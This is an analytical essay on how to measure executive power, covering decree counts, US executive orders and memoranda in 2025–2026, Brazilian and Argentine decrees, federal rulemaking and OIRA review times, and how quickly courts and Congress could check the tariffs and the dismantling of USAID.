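| Type of directive | Difference under divided government | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | −5% | No |
| Proclamations | +17% | No |
| Memoranda and other types | +48% | Yes |
| All types | +25% | Yes |

Executive orders fell slightly, as earlier researchers had found, but presidents issued enough additional memoranda and other directives to raise the total. Kaufman and Rogowski tried all 64 combinations of their control variables and estimated an overall increase every time, which was statistically significant in 62 of them. The result was less robust when they varied the threshold for counting a directive as significant. The estimate was positive at all ten thresholds they tried, but statistically significant only at the three strictest.

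This is good evidence that executive orders alone are an unreliable measure of how often presidents act without Congress. It is less clear whether presidents achieve as much with memoranda, because a memorandum's importance is estimated mainly from how closely its wording resembles that of important orders. If memoranda use similar language to do smaller things, the 25 percent increase overstates how much more presidents do under divided government.

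A switch to memoranda also shows that Congress still has some influence, because a president with nothing to fear from hearings and budget cuts would not need to avoid attention. Congress may therefore affect the form of presidential action without stopping it. It may also stop some action, but Kaufman and Rogowski note that their data cannot show which directives a president wanted to issue but abandoned. Anticipated reactions are as much of a problem for counts of decrees as for measures of volatility and reversals.

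### Decrees that stand until the legislature acts

A US president can usually issue orders only under powers granted by the Constitution or an existing law, and most orders appear to rely on specific laws. Presidents in some other countries can make or change laws by decree. In *Executive Decree Authority* (1998), John Carey and Matthew Shugart distinguished between decree powers granted by a constitution and those delegated by a legislature. They argued that even frequent decrees do not necessarily mean that an executive has usurped the legislature, since a legislative majority may prefer to let the executive act and step in only when it objects.

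An executive's power to rule by decree depends heavily on what happens if the legislature does nothing. In Brazil, a *provisional measure* has the force of law as soon as the president issues it, but lapses unless Congress approves it. The 1988 constitution originally gave Congress 30 days to do so, and presidents responded by reissuing measures that were about to lapse. The measure that introduced Brazil's present currency, the real, in mid-1994 was reissued about a dozen times before Congress made it permanent law a year later.

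A raw count would treat those reissues as a dozen decrees, although the policy stayed essentially the same. In 2001 a constitutional amendment extended the period to 60 days, allowed one renewal and banned reissuing a lapsed measure in the same legislative session. A researcher who counted every reissue would therefore find a very large fall in rule by decree, much of it due only to the change in procedure. It is also unclear how far the earlier reissues were a way to evade Congress. Congress could have rejected the currency measure at any time, and it may have failed to vote because it agreed with the measure, was disorganized or wanted to avoid responsibility.

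Argentina's rules favour the president more. Under a 2006 law, an emergency decree stays in force unless both chambers reject it. President Javier Milei took office in December 2023 with a small minority in each chamber, and within days he issued a decree of more than 300 articles that rewrote or repealed laws on rents, employment and trade. The Senate rejected the decree in March 2024, but the lower house did not, so it remained in force except for sections that courts had suspended.

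The Senate alone could have stopped the same text if Milei had sent it to Congress as a bill, but as a decree it would stand unless both chambers rejected it. This looks much more like evasion than delegation, and it is good evidence that the Senate lacked effective veto power over the decree. Yet in a raw count, it would have the same weight as an emergency decree that moved a small sum between ministries.

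### US executive orders in 2025 and 2026

Trump signed 26 of his 225 executive orders for 2025 on his first day back in office. Biden set the previous first-day record among presidents since Truman, with nine, according to *Trump's drive to be a dictator, in 1 chart*, an analysis of Federal Register data by the left-wing site Daily Kos. *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), published by States United, which backs states' challenges to such orders, counted 143 in the first 100 days. The White House counts 147, so even raw counts differ slightly.

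States United counted 67 more orders from the start of 2026 to 22 October, bringing the second-term total to 292. That is more than Barack Obama or George W. Bush signed in eight years. The 2026 pace, about 83 a year, is much slower than that of 2025.

The Federal Register's numbering supports the slower figure. Executive orders carry consecutive numbers, and the last one of 2025 was number 14371. LegiList's *Executive Orders*, an online directory, dates number 14409 to 2 June 2026, which makes 38 orders in just over five months. STL.News' *Trump’s Second-Term Executive Orders Surpass First-Term Total and Exceed Several Recent Presidents* (2026) reported the same number from the Register in early June. At that rate Trump would sign about 90 in a full year. McQuarrie's *Trump issued four executive orders, two memoranda, and seven proclamations in October* gave a total of 292 at the end of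 October, and Trump signed at least one more on 20 November.

Most of the slowdown had happened by the end of 2025. Trump signed 109 orders by the end of March that year but only 16 in the last three months, and the quarterly totals for 2026 have been between about 15 and 28. The number probably fell because Trump worked through a long list of orders prepared before he took office. Neither Congress nor the courts gained a new veto over executive orders in the spring of 2025.

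All these orders came under unified government, which seems to support the delegation reading. States United also found that Truman, Eisenhower, Clinton, Obama and Biden signed orders faster when their own party controlled Congress. But several recent presidents had unified government only in their first two years, when they also had the most to undo. And in 2025 the Republicans were well short of the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats could block most ordinary bills. Some of the orders may therefore have been a way around the Senate minority, which would not show up in an analysis that classifies years only as unified or divided.

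Trump's first term had the opposite pattern. He signed 86 orders (about 48 a year) before the midterm elections of November 2018, in which Democrats won the House, and 134 (about 61 a year) afterwards. The increase is consistent with presidents using orders to get around an opposing Congress, although the later period also included the pandemic.

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party won both chambers in the November elections, so January 2027 begins a new test of how Trump responds to an opposing Congress. The number of executive orders may not be a good measure of his response. If he followed the post-1945 average and signed 10 percent fewer, the yearly count would fall from about 83 to 75, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between quarters. Memoranda should be more informative, since Kaufman and Rogowski found a much larger change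 there. By McQuarrie's count, Trump had issued 90 memoranda and 192 proclamations in his second term by the end of October 2026. Such a count may miss some memoranda, because they don't have the same publication requirements as executive orders.

One response to the elections was an order signed on 20 November, before the new Congress had met. Democrats had promised to investigate Trump and his allies. Under the order, Congress may not demand information from federal agencies, their employees or contractors without a valid legislative purpose, according to *Trump vrea să limiteze anchetele democraților asupra administrației sale*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Contractors must also tell the White House about such requests and follow its instructions. A dataset that records which party controls Congress on the day of signature will list this as an order under unified government,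 although it was apparently meant to limit a hostile Congress that was about to take over.

### Whether decrees change anything

Counting decrees as evidence of power assumes that they have effects. In *False Front* (2024), Kenneth Lowande argues that presidents often act alone to look in control. Voters and journalists notice when a president signs an order but pay much less attention to what happens afterwards, so a president can benefit from an order that achieves little.

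The White House treats the number of orders as an achievement in itself. Its summary, *Trump Administration Delivers Record-Setting Results Through Executive Action* (2026), appeared ten days after the midterm elections. According to Bolden, in *290 Orders In 21 Months*, the summary mentioned more than 290 orders alongside results such as a fall of over 18 percent in murders and robberies in 2025. Federal policy may have contributed to that fall, but the number of orders is no evidence that it did, because crime can fall for many reasons and most policing in the United States is local.

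The count of orders includes some that failed and does not distinguish them from those that worked. For example, it includes Trump's March 2026 order that the Postal Service write new rules for mail ballots in federal elections. The Postal Service wrote the rules, but a court blocked the mandatory parts and the Supreme Court declined in September to lift the block, so the requirements did not apply to the November elections. The count also includes his order on birthright citizenship, which the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in June.

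Other decrees have large effects. Trump's emergency tariffs changed what importers paid until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law he had relied on did not authorize them. He then announced a 10 percent tariff under a different law. A trade court struck that down in May, and he turned to a third law to impose tariffs on 60 trading partners. A count of decrees would rise with each attempt, so it would partly measure how often the courts had stopped him.

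At least 34 of the 292 orders, or about 12 percent, have faced a challenge in federal court. The lack of challenges to the rest is hard to interpret, because some are clearly lawful and others may change too little for anyone to have grounds to sue. If Lowande is right, a president who cannot get much done may sign more orders to hide it, so his decree count could rise as his influence falls.

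## Time from announcement to implementation

A record of implementation times can show that an order never took effect, whereas a count of decrees includes orders that change nothing. If a government began to use AI, the most visible change would be in its speed. Implementation time is hard to measure because governments rarely keep consistent records of both the announcement and the first practical effect, and many of the actions they announce are never finished.

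### Choosing the dates

Suppose two governments each announce a new housing benefit in a speech. The table shows how many days after the speech each government reaches four milestones.

| Milestone | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 9 | 40 |
| Publication | 14 | 42 |
| Legal effect | 44 | 72 |
| First payment to a tenant | 184 | 100 |

Government A makes the benefit law sooner, but its tenants wait almost twice as long for any money. A researcher who stopped measuring at signature, publication or legal effect would wrongly rank Government A as faster. Stopping early is very tempting because official gazettes print the earlier dates, and often nobody publishes the date of the first payment.

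Some actions, such as repeals, can take effect on the day they become law, whereas a benefit needs staff, forms and a payment system first. A government that switches from creating programmes to abolishing them will therefore look faster even if it does each kind of work at the same speed as before.

The choice of start date can matter even more. In September 2025 President Trump called for public companies to report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sent a proposal to the White House for review on 27 March 2026, just over six months later (Bloomberg, *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review*, 2026). But Trump had already asked the SEC to study the same idea in August 2018, and counting from then gives more than seven and a half years.

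Leaders can also change the measured time by choosing when to announce a plan. Trump's team prepared many of his first-day orders before he took office, so a measure that begins with the announcement leaves out months of drafting. A president who announced the same plans before drafting them would look much slower, even if no one had more power to block him.

### Which stages are vetoes and which are work

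US regulations are useful for studying the stages of executive action because they are numerous and leave dated records. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The days in this table are invented.

| Stage | Days | What takes the time | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 150 | Research, analysis and writing | Nobody formally, though staff can stall |
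| Internal clearance | 30 | Lawyers, budget staff and senior officials read the draft | The head of the agency and, in practice, its lawyers |
| Central review | 60 | The White House and other agencies examine the draft | The White House |
| Public consultation | 60 | People comment and the agency answers | Nobody |
| Legal waiting period | 30 | Those affected prepare | Nobody |
| Delivery | 70 | Staff and contractors put the rule into practice | Nobody formally, but the rule needs their work |

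The whole process takes 400 days. If the agency drafts twice as fast, the process takes 325 days. If the agency skips public consultation instead, the process takes 340 days. A researcher who had only the totals would see similar improvements, even though the public loses its chance to object only when the agency skips consultation.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, carries out central review. Agencies must send it their significant rules before publishing them, usually once as a proposal and again in final form. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, wrote in Bloomberg's *Trump seeks tighter rein on agencies like the SEC* that the office could refuse to let a regulation "get out the door" if it rejected the agency's estimates of costs and benefits.

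OIRA can effectively veto agencies' rules, but it works for the president. If its reviews get shorter, agencies may be less constrained, but the president may be almost as constrained as before. The main exception is that OIRA also consults other agencies, whose specialists may find problems that the president's advisers have missed.

People who comment on a proposed rule cannot block it. But Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that an agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and that anyone who believes the agency broke the required procedure can sue. Consultation can therefore give opponents both information and grounds for a lawsuit.

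The length of a stage is a poor measure of how much blocking power it involves. A draft that spends 60 days at OIRA may wait in a queue for 55 of them. If OIRA hired enough staff to eliminate the queue, the stage would take five days, but OIRA could still refuse the draft. The stage would still take 60 days if OIRA lost its right to refuse but kept the queue.

### What slows US rules down

Legal scholars use the word *ossification* for the idea that required procedures greatly slow rulemaking. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this idea on large collections of federal rules and found little support for it. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and some results suggested that rules subject to procedural requirements were completed faster. Agencies may push hardest on important rules, which also attract the most procedure, so this does not necessarily mean that procedure saves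 time.

The law professor Richard Pierce disagreed. In a 2012 reply quoted in OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, he wrote that every study of economically significant rules had found strong evidence of ossification, with decisions taking "many years to complete". Both sides could be right. Most federal rules are minor, so the average time for all rules could stay low even if the most important ones take years.

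Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) found that central review took longer when OIRA had too few staff for its workload, even for rules that were presidential priorities. A president is unlikely to want his own priorities held up, so this delay reflects state capacity. If software did some of the reviewers' reading, the same people could approve or refuse the same rules sooner.

Officials can also speed up or delay rules according to the opposition they expect, which is another form of anticipated reaction. Rachel Potter (2017) found that agencies delayed rules when the political climate was hostile and hurried them when it was friendly. A dataset of dates does not record the reason for a delay, so a fall in completion times after an election may mean that officials expect less opposition, even if nobody has lost the power to oppose them.

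OIRA's own record contains a striking example. The table uses figures from Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*.

| Year | Reviews completed | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2,523 | 29 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

OIRA's reviews were shortest when it handled the most rules. They lengthened partly because a 1993 executive order limited its work to significant rules, which take longer to examine. The rise after 2011 had a different cause. Senior agency officials told Curtis Copeland, who studied the delays for a federal advisory body, that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. The president's own staff were using a power they already had, and no new veto player had appeared.

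The average review time rose most in 2013, after the election, because a review enters the data only when it ends. Many of the slowest reviews were still open in 2012, so that year's average left them out. The slowdown appeared earlier in the number of completed reviews, which fell by 43 percent in 2012.

### Actions that have not finished

Averaging only the measures that have taken effect can make a government look faster than it is. Suppose a government announces ten measures. Four take effect after 30 days, and the other six are still pending after 300. The average for the four finished measures is 30 days. The median for all ten is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth fastest. Both are still pending, so the median is more than 300 days, but its exact value is not yet known.

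Survival analysis can correct for this, as it does for policies that nobody has yet reversed. Suppose again that four of ten measures take effect on day 30, which leaves 60 percent unfinished. The government announced two of the other six only 100 days ago, so they drop out of the calculation after day 100, when there is no more information about them. One of the remaining four takes effect on day 200, leaving three-quarters of the 60 percent, or 45 percent, unfinished. The estimated median is 200 days because that is when the estimated unfinished share first falls below half. The average for the five finished measures is 64 days.

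This bias is worst just after a change, such as a new government taking office. Suppose half of every government's actions take 30 days and the other half take 300. When a new government has been in office for 100 days, every action that it has both announced and finished took 30 days. Its predecessor's complete record averages 165 days. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that the new government works more than five times as fast, although both work at the same speed.

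Lists of pending actions have the opposite bias. Suppose OIRA receives one easy draft a day, which takes 10 days to review, and one hard draft a day, which takes 100. At any time, about 10 easy drafts and 100 hard ones are pending. Someone who looked only at the list would think hard drafts were ten times as common, even though OIRA receives equal numbers of both.

Researchers also have to decide how to count abandoned actions. If a new president withdraws a predecessor's draft after 200 days, the review has ended but the rule will never take effect. Counting it as a 200-day success would be wrong, and leaving it out would hide a failure. The problem is largest when a new president takes office. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* counts 450 reviews that ended in 2025, 100 of them in January. Many of those 100 were probably drafts from the Biden administration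 that its successor did not want.

### Changing the procedure

A government can speed up through *faster work*, which keeps every review and consent, or through *bypass*, which skips a review or consent that the action previously needed in practice. Either can happen without new technology, because governments write many of their own procedures.

In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, sent agencies a memorandum that shortened OIRA's reviews of deregulatory actions. The 1993 order gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule, with one possible extension of 30 days. Clark set a limit of 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful", meaning that the conflict with the law is clear from the text. The limits are presumptive, and OIRA can take longer to review changes that are complex or likely to end up in court.

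By themselves, the new limits only require faster work, because OIRA can still refuse a draft on the fourteenth day. But reviewers cannot object to problems they lack the time to find. In The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started*, Susan Dudley, who led OIRA under George W. Bush, writes that she expects the office's analysis and its coordination with other agencies to suffer. If she is right, a short enough deadline could make review a formality even though the procedure still includes it.

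In the same memorandum, Clark told agencies to presume that deregulatory actions do not trigger the separate consultations with states and Native American tribes that earlier presidents had ordered. He also urged them to use the *good cause* exception to skip public consultation when repealing rules they consider unlawful. The exception lets an agency issue a rule without first inviting comments if inviting them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

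Clark argues that an agency has no power to keep an unlawful rule, so no comment could change the outcome. That is persuasive when a court has already ruled against the regulation, but Clark also wanted agencies to act on their own current view of the law. A rule's supporters often dispute that it is unlawful, and skipping consultation removes their chance to argue the point before the repeal. Dudley calls this a novel use of the exception and notes that the Supreme Court holds repeals to the same standard as new rules.

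An agency that skips the usual procedure has three main options, which affect the clock differently.

| Type of rule | When it takes effect | When the public can comment |
|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | Immediately | Afterwards |
| Direct final rule | After a delay, if nobody objects | Before it takes effect |
| Final rule without consultation | Immediately | Never |

Anyone can delay a direct final rule by sending an adverse comment, because the agency is then supposed to withdraw the rule and start the ordinary process. An interim final rule is much better for an agency in a hurry, because it takes effect first and the agency is supposed to answer comments and issue a final version later. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study that found agencies had not done so for about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s. A researcher who counts a rule as implemented only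 when the final version appears would therefore classify many of these rules as unfinished, although they have been in force for years.

It is unclear whether agencies now skip consultation more often. Hart-Curran and Kranz also cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped it for about 31 percent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies published no proposal beforehand for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules from 2003 to 2010. The earlier shares are higher, but the methods may differ, so the figures do not prove that the practice has become less common. A better test would be to look at which rules agencies issued without consultation, since many of the exceptions have always been for routine matters.

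Democrats have used these shortcuts too. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for several states that had challenged the Biden Energy Department's direct final rule on cooking appliances (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In June 2026 a judge struck down the Trump administration's $100,000 fee for skilled workers' visas, partly because the government had not invited comments, though another court had upheld the fee (The Regulatory Review, *Week in Review*, 2026). Such rulings come after the rule has been issued, so an action can be recorded as fast and later be found unlawful.

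The clearest bypass may be the Department of Health and Human Services' decision in March 2025 to end its policy of inviting comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts. The department had followed that policy since 1971, although the law exempts these rules. Because the law did not change, a count of constraints based on the statute would show no difference, but the department can now issue some rules without a step that it had needed in practice.

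Hungary's 2011 constitution shows that legislation can take a similar shortcut. Ministers had to publish their draft laws for consultation, but members of parliament did not. Members of parliament from the governing parties introduced the constitution on 14 March 2011, and parliament adopted it 35 days later. It took effect on 1 January 2012, 293 days after its introduction. A researcher who measured only the time until it took effect would miss how little time opponents had before the vote.

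### Review times since October 2025

There is little evidence so far that OIRA's reviews have become dramatically shorter. They had averaged 67 days under the new administration when Clark issued his memorandum, according to American Action Forum's *One Rulemaking and One Memo* (2025). Dudley wrote soon afterwards that reviews had become slightly shorter, but that it was too early to identify a trend. If her data covered only reviews that had begun and ended since the memorandum, they would have left out slow reviews that were still unfinished.

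Estimates for 2025 as a whole conflict. Livingston (2026) found in *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition* that reviews were slightly shorter on average than in Biden's first year, but slightly longer for significant rules. Crews's figures show the reverse, with an overall average of 78 days in 2025, compared with 59 in 2021, and 40 days for economically significant rules, compared with 58. Some of the disagreement may arise because Crews uses calendar years, which include the last weeks of the previous presidency. Neither analysis separates out deregulatory actions, so neither can show whether OIRA is keeping to the new limits.

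The SEC's plan for less frequent company reports is clearly deregulatory, and its review offers one direct check on the 28-day limit. OIRA received the plan on 27 March 2026 and finished in the last week of April, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026). The review took between 31 and 34 days, slightly more than the limit but about half the earlier average. Even a fast review is an extra step for the SEC, which did not have to send its rules to OIRA until February 2025, when Trump's order gave the White House a new veto point over independent agencies.

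OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists the drafts that were pending on 8 September 2026. Of 38 drafts from six departments, 28 had been under review for more than 28 days and eight for more than 90. The oldest, a proposal to tighten eligibility for food assistance, had arrived 319 days earlier. The list does not identify deregulatory actions and, like any list of pending reviews, overrepresents slow ones. But two drafts whose titles refer to "regulatory efficiencies" for biotechnology and fewer administrative requirements in patient care had waited 92 and 68 days respectively. The new limits therefore do not guarantee a quick decision on every draft that an agency presents as reducing its demands.

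Much of the delay occurs before drafts reach OIRA. One of Trump's main deregulatory projects was the repeal of the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The agency planned to complete the repeal in September 2025 but did not send the final version to OIRA until 7 January 2026, Livingston reports. Agencies were already missing many of their planned dates when the memorandum came out, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. In the memorandum, Clark complained that agencies did not seem to be "fully maximizing their energy" in repealing unlawful rules.

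The White House had tried to make inaction harder. OIRA's *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) reminded agencies that by 21 May they had to explain every decision not to repeal a rule they had listed as possibly unlawful. Some officials may still have been stalling, while others may have lacked staff or wanted a repeal that would survive in court. The missed deadlines alone do not show which of these reasons applied.

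Even if OIRA always met its time limits, most rules would not be finished much sooner. Cutting a review from 67 days to 28 saves 39 days, only about 7 percent of the roughly 18 months that SEC rules have historically taken from proposal to final version. Skipping consultation can save far more time, because the agency no longer needs to publish a proposal, wait for comments or answer them. A repeal that relieves a restriction can also avoid the usual 30-day wait before it takes effect. An agency that used all of these shortcuts could repeal a rule within weeks of drafting the repeal, without any new technology.

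## Whether courts and legislatures can act in time

An agency that can repeal a rule within weeks may finish before its opponents can get a judge to stop it. A government's speed therefore matters mainly relative to how quickly those who can object are able to act.

If an action progresses steadily over *T* days and the first order that stops it takes effect on day *C*, the share completed by then is *C*/*T*, or all of it if *C* is larger than *T*. When a court needs 30 days to stop an action, one that takes 180 days is one-sixth done by then, while one that takes 20 days is already complete. The court's powers and speed are the same in both cases, but in the second it can only deal with the consequences.

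This problem affects only checks that operate after an action has begun. A bill that needs a chamber's vote cannot become law until the chamber votes, so a faster government gains no advantage over the chamber. Courts usually act afterwards, and so does Congress when a president uses powers that it has already delegated. These later checks can lose much of their force because the executive finishes its work sooner, even if no one bypasses them.

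### The emergency tariffs

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and several laws let presidents impose them within limits. In 2025 Trump relied instead on a 1977 emergency powers law that no president had used for tariffs before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). He announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China on 1 February and on almost all US trading partners on 2 April.

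President Trump could then change tariff rates overnight. Within days of the April announcement, he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. Together with an earlier tariff, this brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, 56 days after the April announcement, and an appeals court agreed on 29 August. But courts suspended these rulings while the government appealed, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court ended the tariffs on 20 February 2026, 324 days after the announcement and 268 days after the first ruling.

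By then the government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers, according to customs figures in Liberty Justice Center's *Project TERRA*. The Supreme Court did not address refunds. On 4 March the trade court ordered the customs agency to start paying them, but a senior customs official replied that the agency lacked the technology and staff to comply at once, Orrick's *CBP Outlines IEEPA Tariff Refund Process* (2026) reports. The first phase of a refund system opened on 20 April, according to Braumiller Law Group's *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay* (2026).

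By early August, the government had refunded about $100 billion in tariffs, or 60 percent of the total (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump administration refunds roughly US$100 billion in tariffs*, 2026). By 26 October, the customs agency had validated claims worth nearly $138 billion, a step that comes before payment (National Law Review, *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*). In December, the agency was still extending the refund system to other kinds of imports (McLoone, *Customs Working On Next Phases For IEEPA Refund System*, 2026).

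Refunds go to the importer or agent that paid the tariff, as NRF's *IEEPA tariff refunds are moving forward* (2026) explains, so they don't reach everyone who bore the cost. Some of the money is reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*, but shoppers who have sued retailers for a share face the argument that they received their goods at the agreed price. The government is also appealing against orders to refund importers who never sued, mainly over older imports on which customs had already settled the final bill.

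The ruling did not end the wider policy of high tariffs. Trump's replacement 10 percent tariff rested on a 1974 law that allows such tariffs for up to 150 days. The trade court ruled against it on 7 May, roughly halfway through that period, but an appeals court suspended the decision and the tariff ran until it expired in July, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*. The appeal could still lead to refunds. Using Treasury data, Baranovsky (2026) found in *Charted* that gross tariff receipts, including those from tariffs under other laws, stayed between $21.9 billion and $25.3 billion a month from April to September, about three times their level before 2025.

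### The dismantling of USAID

Courts acted much sooner when the administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed much of America's foreign aid. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new aid spending. A week later, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, arrived at the agency's headquarters.

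The judge's opinion in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk* describes the next two weeks almost day by day. USAID put 58 senior officials on leave on 27 January. Two security officials tried to keep the DOGE team away from classified material on 1 February and were themselves put on leave. By 2 February, 2,000 email accounts no longer worked. The headquarters closed on 3 February, and by the evening of 4 February more than 2,100 employees were on leave.

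Unions sued on 6 February, and a judge ruled the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. He ordered USAID to reinstate the 2,140 employees then on leave and stop putting others on leave. The agency had planned to add another 2,104 at 11:59 that night, bringing the total to almost 90 percent of its 4,765 directly employed staff. A ruling one day later would have come after all the planned leave had begun. The formula for steady progress fits this case poorly because half of the leave was due in the final minute of the eleventh day.

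The brief protection ended on 21 February, when the judge let his order lapse. Two days later, the agency put nearly all its remaining staff on leave.

The Global Health Council and other aid organizations sued separately over the money. Two days later, on 13 February, another judge barred the government from freezing payments on existing contracts. A week after that, he found that the government had not substantially complied (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Global Health Council v. Trump*). On 5 March the Supreme Court let stand his order to pay nearly $2 billion for work completed before 13 February (SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*).

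Meanwhile the government was ending individual awards. *Evidence of Government Non Compliance*, by Public Citizen, which represented some of the plaintiffs, cites government filings as showing that terminations sped up after the February order and eventually covered more than 90 percent of USAID's awards. An injunction in March stopped the government from giving effect to terminations made between 20 January and 13 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's later order in *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State* (2025). That part of the injunction did not cover later terminations.

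On 18 March a judge in Maryland found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by closing USAID. He ordered them to stop and to restore employees' access to the agency's computer systems. He also required steps that would let USAID return to its headquarters if the employees won a final ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Judge orders DOGE to stop efforts to dismantle USAID*. But according to PubKGroup, he did not order anyone to rebuild the agency. An appeals court suspended the injunction ten days later.

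The courts could restore email accounts and make the government pay for finished work, but they could do much less for programmes that had already shut down. An aid group that has dismissed its nurses and closed its clinics cannot reopen as soon as it is paid, and late payment cannot make up for the medicine its patients missed.

### When Congress runs out of time

Saldinger (2025), in *Judge finds DOGE's shutdown of USAID 'likely' unconstitutional*, reported that the Maryland judge also found the shutdown had deprived Congress of its authority to decide "whether, when, and how" to close an agency it had created. On 3 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to congressional leaders that he intended to begin consulting them about a possible reorganization. Musk had announced the shutdown just after midnight that day, and the headquarters was already closed.

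An executive can also defeat a legislature without acting quickly, by waiting for a deadline to pass. On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4 billion in foreign aid it had already approved. A 1974 law gives Congress 45 days to consider such a request, but the money was due to expire on 30 September, 33 days later. A judge ordered the government to spend it by then. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding it while the case continued (Law360's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*). The deadline passed four days later, and Congress had not voted to cancel the money.

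Congress can remove its disadvantage by requiring its consent in advance. The Congressional Research Service notes that some bills introduced since 2025 would let a president impose tariffs only after Congress had approved them. Inaction by Congress, which now leaves a tariff in force, would then stop it. But the president could veto any such bill.

### First orders and effective blocks

The table compares eight disputed actions. The days run from the order, announcement or first practical step that began each one.

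| Action | Days to first court order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Order to end birthright citizenship for some children | 3 | The order never took effect |
| Withholding of $4 billion in aid | 6 | The Supreme Court suspended the ruling, and the money passed its deadline |
| Leave for USAID staff | 11 | The court order lapsed after two weeks |
| Mail-ballot rule | At most 24 | The Supreme Court left the block in place for the November 2026 elections |
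| Freeze on foreign aid | 24 | The government ended most USAID awards individually |
| DOGE's shutdown of USAID | 50 | An appeals court suspended the injunction |
| Worldwide emergency tariffs | 56 | Courts suspended the ruling, and the tariffs lasted until day 324 |
| Replacement 10 percent tariff | 76 | An appeals court suspended the ruling, and the tariff ran for its full 150 days |

In half of these cases a higher court suspended the first order, so the time to that order is a poor estimate of *C*. These disputes are prominent, though, and the proportion may be quite different among ordinary ones. States United counts a broader set of 246 court cases against the administration in Trump's first term, of which the administration won 22 percent. That win rate doesn't measure how much the administration had completed by the time it lost.

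The citizenship order shows that slow final review can be harmless. The order applied only to children born more than 30 days after Trump signed it, which gave opponents time to act before it affected anyone. A judge blocked it on the third day, and other court orders kept it from taking effect for the 17 months until the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional in June 2026.

Opponents can also sue too early. Trump signed his order on mail ballots on 31 March 2026, and a court blocked key parts of it in June. The Supreme Court lifted that block on 24 August because the states had sued before the government carried out the order. The Postal Service's rule had taken effect three days earlier, so the states sued again and won a new block well before the elections. If an agency could carry out an order within a day of announcing it, opponents would have almost no time to sue before it was too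 late.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for people who had not joined the lawsuit. A court may therefore stop a policy for some people while it continues for others until they sue, or until a judge lets them proceed as a group.

### What a late ruling can still do

A court that rules late can still undo some of the harm and discourage a repeat. This defence of slow review works best when the main harm is a payment the government recorded. The tariffs come fairly close to this case, because customs knew who had paid and how much, and owes importers interest too. But a refund a year later does little for a small company that closed because it couldn't afford the tariff.

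Reinstatement can work when dismissed employees are still available and their workplace still exists. After DOGE dismissed staff who safeguarded nuclear weapons, the agency responsible had to rescind some of the dismissals. Reinstatement is a much weaker remedy for USAID employees, who would need an agency to return to. It also doesn't suit actions that are completed quickly, such as disclosing a secret or deporting someone to a country that refuses to send them back.

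A late ruling may matter most for the precedent it sets. No president can now use the 1977 law to raise a tariff from 34 to 125 percent within days. The 1974 law that Trump turned to next caps the rate at 15 percent, and his later tariffs on 60 trading partners were between 10 and 12.5 percent. But the limit is far from complete. He has also put 50 percent tariffs on Canadian goods under a 1930 law, and former trade officials have told the trade court that he is using that law to get around limits set by the courts, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

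Deterrence depends on how much an executive gains before losing in court. Suppose a president gains one point for each day a policy is in force and loses 100 points if a court rules against it. If courts stop the policy after 30 days, he ends up 70 points worse off and has reason not to try it. If they take 324 days, he comes out 224 points ahead despite losing the case. Refunds return the tariff revenue but don't undo concessions that other countries made while the tariffs were in force.

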